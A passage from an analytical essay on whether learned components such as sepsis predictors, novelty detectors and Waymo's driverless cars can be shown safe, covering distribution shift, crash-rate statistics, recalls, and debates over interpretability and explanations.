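Performance can also stay steady over time. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the second version of a sepsis prediction model on visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in early 2023. They then ran it on 198,494 visits to the same hospitals between March and August 2024, without showing its scores to clinicians, and detected no decline from week to week.

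The average over those visits hid large differences within the hospitals. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.76 in intensive care. The results also depended on how sepsis was defined. When Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same patients and scores, the AUROC for whole visits was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94. Under the definition used in training, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactic acid test, which doctors commonly do when they suspect sepsis. The program was therefore less useful as an early warning than its overall result suggested.

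### Why novelty detectors miss things

If a component could recognise every input unlike its training examples, it could hand those cases to a fallback, and distribution shift would cause delays instead of accidents. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) and a longer version by the same team, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), prove that no learner can do this in general. The proof concerns learners trained only on familiar inputs. To succeed, such a learner must accept familiar inputs and flag unfamiliar ones with an error rate that approaches the best possible as its training examples increase, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

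One obstacle to detecting unfamiliar scenes is that some familiar scenes can look the same to the detector. Suppose that a tenth of familiar scenes, and all unfamiliar ones, reach the detector as the same grey blur. If one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, accepting the blur as familiar leads to errors in 0.1 percent of scenes, and flagging it leads to errors in about 10 percent. If half of all scenes are unfamiliar, accepting it leads to errors in 50 percent and flagging it in 5 percent. The training examples include no unfamiliar scenes, so they are the same in both situations, and no learner can make the right choice in both.

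Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never look alike. They showed that, under this condition, detectors built from standard networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that requirement, but there are so many possible images that this offers little practical reassurance. A learner with no further assumptions could not accept an image it had not seen, because any such image might be an unfamiliar one.

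Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened this result but also found a condition under which a learner can succeed. If every unfamiliar input lies more than a fixed distance from every familiar one, the learner can accept an input only when it lies within that distance of a training example. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it rejects few familiar ones. Virani and colleagues' epistemic classifier uses essentially the same fixed radius. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors do well on standard tests partly because the unfamiliar images in those tests are far from the familiar ones. Engineers who rely on this result must therefore show that the same gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs on the streets where the shuttle drives.

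Modern detectors of unfamiliar inputs compare a network's internal activations instead of pixels, because distance in pixels is a poor measure of how much the content of two images differs. The National Academies explain why this method can fail. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If it learned to tell cars from lorries by their length and height, a novel vehicle that differs in some other way may produce the same activations as an ordinary car, so the detector would not recognise it as new.

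*Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) illustrates the problem with a 2022 experiment in which Dietterich and Alex Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in a standard collection of small photographs, then showed it the other four. Training had moved the six known classes away from the centre of the activation space. Most of the novel images stayed near the centre, but many were among images of known classes, where a detector could not distinguish them. Networks trained on far more varied images have since brought what Dietterich calls major improvements in detecting novelty, because they have features that describe many things they were never required to name. He still concludes that "no method can guarantee to detect all novelty".

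Novelty detectors are also difficult to test. The National Academies observe that engineers who collect novel inputs will usually want to train on them, after which the inputs are no longer novel. Engineers can hold some back for testing, but the result is valid only if those inputs represent future novel inputs, and nobody can test that before deployment.

### Keeping the assumption approximately true

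The assumption that operating conditions resemble test conditions only has to hold where and while the system is used. Engineers can keep it close to true there by restricting the operating domain, watching for changes and retraining. Dietterich, like the National Academies, would also collect data for each scenario so that the error rate is low in all of them. The system would then rely less on the assumption from the start, because a change in how often each scenario occurs would matter less.

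Simulation helps find the rare cases. In one method he describes, a program changes how other vehicles behave in recorded scenes until the driving system fails. This raised collisions by 376 percent, and retraining on the altered scenes then reduced the share of cases with a collision to 17.7 percent. Another method searched for failures of a runway detector. More than 57 percent of the cases it chose were failures, compared with 0.6 percent of random cases. Weighting each case by how common it is in normal operation then gave an estimated failure probability of 0.58 percent, which engineers can recalculate with new weights if operations change. Both methods fill gaps in the data by relying on a simulator, and that reliance is another of the three causes of shift.

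Monitoring during service works well for frequent errors. Suppose people check 1,000 of the pedestrian detector's scenes every week. They will find about three errors if the error rate is 0.29 percent, and ten or eleven if it is 1.05 percent. An alarm set at eight errors would go off by mistake about one week in 100 at the lower rate, and would have about an 80 percent chance each week of catching a rise to the higher rate.

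Monitoring failures is a poor way to detect changed conditions when the failures are rare. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles that each run ten hours a day, with one fatal collision per ten million hours, would have one every 1,000 days on average. If a change in conditions made the shuttles ten times as dangerous, fatal collisions would still be 100 days apart on average, and the first sign of the change might be a death. Dietterich therefore recommends counting anomalies and near misses, which are much more common. These can still be missed, as in his example of a pedestrian who jumps out of the way of a car, which then records that it kept the required two metres. To count this as a near miss, the monitoring system has to calculate what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

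The component may also influence the answers that people use to check it. The study of four health systems counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that this could make the program look more accurate than it is, and say the problem has no standard solution. They were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates stayed at their earlier level after the new version began raising alerts.

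Retraining corrects the errors that monitoring finds. The National Academies consider it a requirement for any system that will meet new kinds of objects. They describe an "outer loop" in which engineers detect something new, collect data on it, retrain the component and adjust the rest of the system. But retraining changes the component, so part of the old test record no longer applies. Someone also has to protect the public while the loop runs. If a new type of electric scooter appears in town and the engineers need three months to collect photographs, retrain and test, the shuttle must either stop running during that time or drive with a detector that may not recognise the scooter.

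This defence is convincing for changes in the frequency of known cases, which engineers can measure without labels, and for changes that a modest number of labelled cases would reveal. It is weakest for cases that nobody has foreseen and the novelty detector does not flag. Critics are right that the assumption cannot be checked in advance for such cases, and the system's safety then depends on a guard that works without identifying the input.

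### Evidence that would settle the matter for one system

Measurement can address most of the disagreement about a particular shuttle or hospital. The most useful test is a silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham, in which the component runs where it will be used but nobody acts on its outputs. A human driver could take the shuttle round its new route while the detector records its outputs. People who cannot see those outputs would then label the scenes, and their labels would supply the information about λ that photographs alone do not contain.

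The trial should measure the error rate in each scenario and how often each scenario occurs. If the error rates match those in the earlier tests and only the frequencies differ, engineers can calculate the new overall rate with some confidence. If the error rates within scenarios have changed, the earlier results do not predict performance in the new conditions, even if the photographs look similar. The first version of Epic's sepsis program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan. A trial of this kind can detect such a failure before the program issues its first alert.

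To check for unfamiliar inputs that the novelty detector missed, a separate team could regularly review a random sample of the scenes it had accepted. If they found none in 3,000 scenes, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.1 percent of the scenes accepted in that period should have been flagged. Engineers would also need to record how long each past change went unnoticed, because the harm to the public while the assumption is false equals that delay multiplied by the extra risk per hour.

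## Whether enough experience can be gathered: the record of driverless cars

A silent trial can show within weeks how often the shuttle's detector misses people on a new route, but deaths are too rare for it to show how often the shuttle would kill someone. Defenders of the track record think that large fleets in public service can now supply this evidence, even though tests could not. Critics reply that even a large fleet can't gather enough evidence about the rarest and worst failures, and that the public bears the risk while the record grows. Driverless taxis are the best case for examining this disagreement because Waymo has published results covering more than 250 million miles.

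### The mileage needed to show a low death rate

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel before anyone could compare their death rate with that of human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

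Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers can take far longer. If H is the human death rate per mile and λ is the fleet's, the number of miles needed is

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

The 1.645 comes from requiring 95 percent confidence, and the 0.842 from requiring an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the fleet's death rate is 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, n is about 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also give a figure of 5 billion miles, which would give the study only a 50 percent chance of detecting the improvement. If the death rate is 5 percent lower, n rises to 215 billion miles.

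They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release. Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo reports driving over 4 million miles a week, and at that rate it would pass 275 million in about 16 months. Waymo also claims an improvement much larger than a fifth, and the formula requires far fewer miles when the gap between H and λ is wide. But Waymo's cars drove these miles in public service, so the mileage doesn't contradict the conclusion about testing before release.

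The human rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. At the 2022 figure of 1.34, a fleet would need only about 224 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate as low as the human one.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

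| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected of human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |

Waymo's researchers calculated the human figures from police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes. They also raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82. They did not correct the figures for serious injuries or airbags in this way,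 which probably favours the human drivers. They could not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

Waymo calculates its confidence intervals with an exact method for counts of rare events. For three crashes, this gives an expected number between 0.6 and 8.8. If the human figure of 58 is exact, the true reduction in serious crashes is between about 85 and 99 percent, which is a large improvement even at the lower end. This range accounts only for chance, not for errors in the human figure.

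The reduction also varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up almost half of its injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the figures do not show how often its car was the one behind.

Waymo did the analysis itself. Peer-reviewed journals have published its methods and two earlier comparisons, one at 7.1 million miles, which found 80 percent fewer injury crashes, and one at 56.7 million. The figures for 271.3 million miles are a company statement, but Waymo calculated them with the same methods, and the underlying crash reports go to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can investigate inconsistencies. Outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation, using mileage that Waymo supplies.

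Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. A peer-reviewed study of 3.8 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 76 percent fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a follow-up at 25.3 million miles. Bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all human drivers and 90 percent lower than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features, so Waymo's advantage does not depend on comparing it with old cars. Waymo says the follow-up is still under peer review.

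Much less is known about other fleets. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reported driverless crashes to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. It compares the mix of crash types with that of human drivers, but it has no mileage data, so it can't give crash rates. Waymo's good record is no evidence that another company's cars, with different sensors and software, are equally safe.

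### What the record shows about deaths

At the 2013 rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would result in about three deaths. A fleet no better than human drivers would have about a 5 percent chance of covering that distance without a death. Waymo has therefore just reached the mileage at which a record without deaths would begin to be evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. But its published figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether any of the three crashes in that category were fatal. Waymo says it does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

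The mileage needed rises with every death. The table assumes that each death is a separate event, that no more deaths occur, and that Waymo keeps driving 4 million miles a week.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million | When Waymo would reach them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | July 2026 |
| 1 | 435 million | April 2027 |
| 2 | 578 million | December 2027 |
| 3 | 711 million | August 2028 |

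These thresholds are rough because the rate of 1.09 counts all American road deaths, including those on freeways and motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison counts vehicles in crashes on city streets. The choice of unit changes the rate: if two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A fair comparison of deaths needs a rate for human drivers on the same roads and in the same unit, which Waymo's researchers have published for later use.

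Even so, the question looks much easier to answer than it did in 2016. If Waymo's true death rate were 80 percent below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, it would have about an 87 percent chance of reaching 578 million miles with no more than two deaths. Waymo could then show that its rate is lower than that of human drivers, but it would still know little about how much lower, because two deaths are compatible with a wide range of rates.

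Until then, the evidence about deaths is indirect. Waymo's advantage is greater for serious crashes than for injuries in general, and if that pattern extends to fatal crashes, deaths should have fallen at least as steeply. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it took the place of the other driver. Both arguments rely on the assumption that driverless cars would kill people in the same kinds of crash as human drivers. A software fault might cause a kind of crash that human drivers hardly ever have, and neither data on minor injuries nor reconstructions of human crashes would reveal it.

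A count of deaths also doesn't show who was at fault. In August 2026, CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported a death in Dallas, a city outside Waymo's published comparison. Another car hit the man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. Counting such deaths regardless of fault is fair if the human figures also include them, but there are so few deaths in total that one like this could delay the result by months.

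### Failures that crash rates miss

In San Francisco in 2023, another car threw a pedestrian under a Cruise driverless taxi, which then dragged the victim for several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, and Bloomfield and Rushby think its poor initial response probably contributed. This accident would appear in a table of crash rates as one serious crash that another driver started. The table would not show that the taxi drove on with a person underneath it, a fault that could affect every car running the same software. The accident also shows that a fleet's record may end abruptly, long before it is large enough to support any conclusion about deaths.

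Waymo's recalls mostly concern behaviour that has injured nobody, so its injury rates don't reflect that behaviour. A recall usually means new software for the whole fleet. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The Austin school district counted 19 cases, including one in which a pupil was still crossing the road. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, this happened because the software was designed not to hold up buses. When a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could treat the car as being in the bus's way and make it drive on.

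Waymo updated the software by 17 November 2025. Its chief safety officer later told KSAT that the cars were now better than human drivers in this respect (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that by then the school district had already listed at least five violations that happened after Waymo told it the problem was fixed. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

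Other recalls involved conditions that were rare or new to the cars:

- In April 2026, an empty Waymo slowed down for a flooded road but drove into it. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and that regulators estimated that all of them had the defect.
- Waymo's cars entered closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, which led to a recall of 3,871 vehicles, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026).
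- In November 2026, California barred the cars from its freeways after further incidents of this kind, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also describes a recall over officers directing traffic by hand, which followed a collision.

None of the freeway incidents caused a collision. But Waymo compared its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, so its low crash rates are not evidence about their safety on freeways.

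A low crash rate may also not show whether a car drove carefully enough. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* (2026) reports that NHTSA is asking whether the car showed enough caution for a school area. A careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared.

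### Pooling software versions and cities

Waymo's cars drove the 271.3 million miles using many versions of its software, but a passenger rides with only one of them. The school bus recall shows how much the version can matter. It covered about 11 weeks of releases, from 20 August 2025 until just before 5 November.

At 4 million miles a week, a release that lasted 11 weeks would cover 44 million miles. At the human rate, we would expect about half a death over that distance. Even a release three times as deadly as human drivers would have about one chance in four of killing no one. Serious injuries would make a dangerous release easier to detect, because human drivers would have about nine such crashes over that distance, while Waymo averages about one every 90 million miles. A release as dangerous as human drivers would probably stand out, but only after it had injured people.

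Waymo replies that researchers have long pooled data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, to find out whether technologies such as automatic emergency braking save lives. It adds that recent miles dominate its total. About 37 percent of its miles come from the first half of 2026. Its published reduction in serious crashes rose from 92 percent at the end of 2025 to 95 percent in June 2026, which suggests that the number of serious crashes stayed at about three while the cars drove another 100 million miles. That number may still rise, because Waymo does not count a crash as serious until it obtains the police report.

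This is a good reply if the question is whether Waymo's service has made the streets safer so far. It doesn't justify the next release, and Waymo doesn't claim that it does. The company decides whether a release is safe enough by checking it against a safety case beforehand, and later uses the crash record to test whether that process works. The record supports a general claim about how well Waymo develops software, which could be true even though a particular release drives past school buses.

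Pooling cities causes a similar problem. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90 percent lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and 65 percent lower in Los Angeles. Most of the difference comes from the human drivers, who have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but 54 percent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers over the same miles, so the overall figure depends mostly on San Francisco. The reduction in a new city is likely to depend on how dangerous its streets are.

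The comparison also leaves out cities while the cars are new to them. Waymo (2025) excluded Atlanta and Mountain View from its September 2025 data because it had driven too few miles there. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars in these data drove only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance.

### Koopman's objection to learning on public roads

A fleet of driverless cars gathers its record by exposing people to a risk that nobody has yet measured, including pedestrians who, unlike the passengers, have not chosen to take part. Philip Koopman criticises this kind of bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience.

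One reply is that early exposure is small because early fleets are small. Over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, a fleet with the human death rate would have caused about 0.08 deaths on average, and a fleet ten times as deadly would have caused about 0.8. Injury crashes would have revealed the deadlier fleet much sooner than deaths would. But these figures also support Koopman's argument, because those miles could give almost no direct evidence about deaths, and the operator had to expand the fleet to get that evidence.

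Bloomfield and Rushby defend expansion under a British rule that risks must be "As Low As Reasonably Practicable", and Koopman accepts expansion where there is justified confidence at the start. The disagreement is therefore about whether an operator of learned components can have such confidence. Waymo's safety case is meant to justify it, but the company was also confident in its school bus repair, which failed.

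Waymo also cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, where Kalra and Paddock did their work. It found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a serious argument for accepting imperfect cars, but it assumes that the cars are already at least slightly safer, and an operator can't use its early miles to show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies in which companies, insurers, governments and consumers share the liability, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

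### Evidence that would settle the question

More miles will probably settle whether Waymo's average death rate on city streets is below the human average, if Waymo publishes fatal crashes separately and compares them with a matching human rate. Waymo should also fix the mileage of each comparison in advance, because someone who checks the total every week and stops at a favourable moment has more than a 5 percent chance of being misled.

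Judging the safety of a particular release, or of the cars in rare situations, requires different data. Regulators would need the mileage of each software version, with freeways and night driving listed separately. They would also need to know how often the cars meet each hazard. Nineteen violations would be alarming in 100 encounters with stopped school buses and much less so in 100,000. Waymo's statement to KSAT gave neither the number of encounters nor a figure for human drivers, so readers could not check the claim that its cars were better.

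The National Academies propose that an independent, publicly funded body receive regular reports of crashes and near misses in which a learned system misinterpreted its surroundings. The body would analyse the causes and publish its findings, as happens in aviation. Experts would keep changing the test scenarios to reflect recent failures, so that companies could not design their systems to pass a known test. Reporting near misses would address the weakness the school bus cases exposed, because a dangerous act would count even when nobody was hurt. To judge near misses, the body would need the cars' sensor recordings as well as the companies' summaries.

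No amount of reporting can rule out a fault that has not yet appeared. The calculations above treat crashes as independent events, which is roughly right for human drivers in different cars. But thousands of Waymos run the same software, so they can all share a fault, and the flood recall covered the whole fleet. A fault that appears only in an earthquake could cause no crashes for years and then injure many people at once.

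### Why the answer may not extend to aircraft or nuclear plants

At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about nine million hours of driving. Showing that a system meets the aviation rate for catastrophic failures would take about three billion hours. All the aircraft of a given type fly only about a third of that over their whole service life, so even a full fleet could not gather enough evidence.

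Driverless cars also have an easier standard to beat than learned components in airliners. Human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, so a new system can be far from perfect and still save lives. In an airliner, a learned component would often replace conventional equipment that already meets very strict requirements, so matching the average human pilot would not be enough to justify the change.

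Nuclear plants offer even less experience, because a shutdown system is needed only when something else has gone wrong. If 100 reactors each had one emergency shutdown a year, showing that a learned shutdown system fails less than once in 10,000 demands would take about 30,000 successful shutdowns, or 300 years. Bloomfield and Rushby accept some learning by doing where society can tolerate a few failures, but not as the main strategy where a single failure could do irreversible harm.

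## Whether justification requires understanding how the output was produced

When no fleet can gather enough operating experience to justify confidence in a system, that confidence has to come from something else. In aviation and nuclear power, it has come largely from engineers' knowledge of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that strong assurance of a component requires such knowledge, which nobody has for learned components. Reliabilists reply that a good enough record justifies an output even if nobody can say how the component produced it. Explanationists, who follow Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, think that only a good explanation can justify a claim about new conditions.

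The two groups who ask for understanding want to understand different things. Bloomfield and Rushby want to know how the component works, so that engineers can predict what it will do in untested cases, while explanationists want to know why the world behaves as it does. For example, an engineer could trace every step by which a network uses snow to tell bears from dogs and learn nothing about the animals themselves.

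### How a mechanism shows when a record will stop holding

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that even a long record needs support from analysis, because engineers have to rule out effects that build up in the software over time.

Suppose the shuttle's conventional braking program counts hundredths of a second and fails when the count reaches 2³¹, which takes about 248 days without a restart. A thousand shuttles that restart every night could drive a million hours without a failure. Anyone who read the code could predict that if the operator then stopped restarting them, they would all fail about 248 days later.

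A reliabilist can correctly answer that the record covered only shuttles that restarted every night. But those shuttles had many other things in common, and the record does not show which of them mattered. Engineers can find this out for the braking program by reading its code, but they cannot find it out for the detector by reading its parameters.

### Explanations that reach beyond the data

Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, gives the example of the Sun. Every past sunrise suggests that the Sun will keep rising, but astronomers can predict that it will die in billions of years because they have a theory of how stars work.

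Deutsch's test of a good explanation is whether it is hard to vary. The Greek myth that the goddess Demeter's grief causes winter would work equally well with another goddess. The modern explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, has no parts that could be replaced this way, and it implies that Australia has summer during Europe's winter.

Habaraduwa also describes how Carl Friedrich Gauss predicted the position of the asteroid Ceres from 22 observations, which an astronomer made in 1801 before it disappeared in the Sun's glare. Habaraduwa treats Gauss's method as prediction without explanation, but the case supports explanationism more than this suggests. Gauss had to find only six numbers, because Kepler's laws had already fixed the general shape of the orbit. A flexible curve fitted to the same 22 observations could have given almost any later position for Ceres.

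Explanations can also extrapolate wrongly. Newton's theory of gravity was hard to vary and succeeded for two centuries, but it gives a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury. Trusting the best surviving explanation is therefore still induction, as it was for Popper. Requiring an explanation would also rule out human drivers, since nobody can fully explain how a driver recognises a pedestrian. Habaraduwa acknowledges that driving examiners test practical skills and take the rest partly on faith. Explanationists have a good argument that explanations reach further than data, but their argument that people may never rely on a track record without an explanation is weaker.

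### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case against requiring explanations. As *Data over dialogue* (2025) recounts, doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without being sure why it works. Penicillin and paracetamol were in wide use for decades before anyone understood how they worked. London concludes that medical AI should prioritise accuracy over interpretability where the two conflict.

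Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on theories. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well, so a doctor who trusted the trials over the theory would have treated patients better.

*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) replies that medicine already demands different levels of understanding for different tools, and that researchers should keep trying to learn why treatments work. A doctor who knows that penicillin stops bacteria from building cell walls can predict that it will fail against *Mycoplasma*, bacteria that cause some pneumonias and have no cell wall. From the records of pneumonia patients in general, the doctor could learn only that penicillin usually works.

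The drug comparison is therefore convincing for a component that people use under the conditions of its trial. It is less convincing for the shuttle's detector, because conditions on the streets change.

Other philosophers object that the most accurate program may not give patients the best results. Suppose an opaque program is right in 92 of 100 cases and doctors always accept its answer. Suppose also that an interpretable program is right in only 90, but doctors can see its reasoning and correct a third of its errors. Doctors using the interpretable program would reach the right answer in about 93 cases, provided they never reject a correct one. The objection depends on whether explanations help people catch errors.

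### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that it is usually unnecessary to choose between accuracy and interpretability. When the inputs are meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure, she finds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did.

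Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 items of information. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of these rules applies:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

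On data from Broward County, Florida, a short list of rules for predicting rearrest and the proprietary model COMPAS had similar error rates. The short list is also easier to use correctly because it needs fewer entries. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 percent chance of containing at least one mistake.

Rudin objects to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. A simpler model that always matched the original would make the original unnecessary, and one that matches it 90 percent of the time is wrong about what the original does in the other 10 percent of cases. The simpler model may also use different information to reach the same answers. ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race because the simple model did. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race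 at all, since its scores could depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require developers to report how well interpretable methods perform. Both proposals are reasonable, and the first avoids London's objection because it does not reduce accuracy. They are less helpful for the shuttle because nobody has a short list of rules for finding people among pixels, although Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability into vision systems without losing accuracy. Habaraduwa adds that even a readable model does not explain why its rules hold. The CORELS list gives no reason why young men are arrested more often, so a reader could not tell from it whether a change in policing had made the rule obsolete.

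### Testing heatmaps on scrambled networks

For image classifiers, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The simplest kind calculates, for each pixel xᵢ, how fast the score S of the chosen class changes with that pixel:

∂S/∂xᵢ

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, although it could only guess on new images. A map that explains the original network should change greatly in both tests.

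The simple gradient map passed, as did GradCAM, a popular method that uses a late layer of the network. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every parameter was random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. In maps from other methods, people could still make out the bird in the photograph after several layers had been randomized. An engineer who judged the maps by eye might have accepted them as explanations of a network whose parameters were random.

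*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the parameter test's result depends on the images and the task. Guided BackProp passed when the images contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. A failure may therefore reflect the choice of images. Passing does not prove that a map is right, because nobody has the correct map to compare it with. Rudin points out that even an accurate map shows only where the relevant pixels are. In her example, which uses one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

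### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An imperfect explanation might still help a person notice a wrong output. Without such help, a wrong output can mislead even experienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. The experiment did not test whether explanations would help.

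Three other papers discuss experiments that tested explanations of AI outputs. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heatmap added. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays with or without explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations and separated correct from wrong advice.

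| Experiment and measure | AI answer only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons: accuracy | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Written explanations: correct advice followed | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Written explanations: wrong advice overridden | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The neurosurgeons' gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The radiologists' gain was real, but it came from fewer false alarms, since both groups found 90.4 percent of the diseased lungs. In the experiment with written explanations, people followed correct advice more often but were no more likely to override wrong advice.

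The last result shows why overall accuracy can mislead. If 90 of 100 pieces of advice are correct, those figures imply that explanations raise the number of right decisions from about 67 to 71. But people would accept about six of the ten wrong pieces with or without explanations. A trial that reported only accuracy would make it look as if explanations helped people catch wrong advice.

Some results are more favourable. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that explanations of wrong predictions led some readers of radiology reports to the right answer. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations that pointed to specific evidence did not make people more likely to accept wrong fact-checking verdicts, unlike the summaries in earlier research. But *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* counted 13 studies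 of performance, of which five found that explanations helped, six found no effect and two found harm. These mixed results do not support an assurance case that relies on people to catch a component's errors by reading its explanations.

### Internal mechanisms and stated reasoning

Some researchers try to identify a network's mechanism directly by linking groups of its artificial neurons to concepts. Bloomfield and Rushby welcomed this work in 2025 but judged it "still some way from the understanding required for assurance". To rely on the shuttle's detector, engineers would need to know both that some group of neurons responds to people and that nothing else in the network can override that group.

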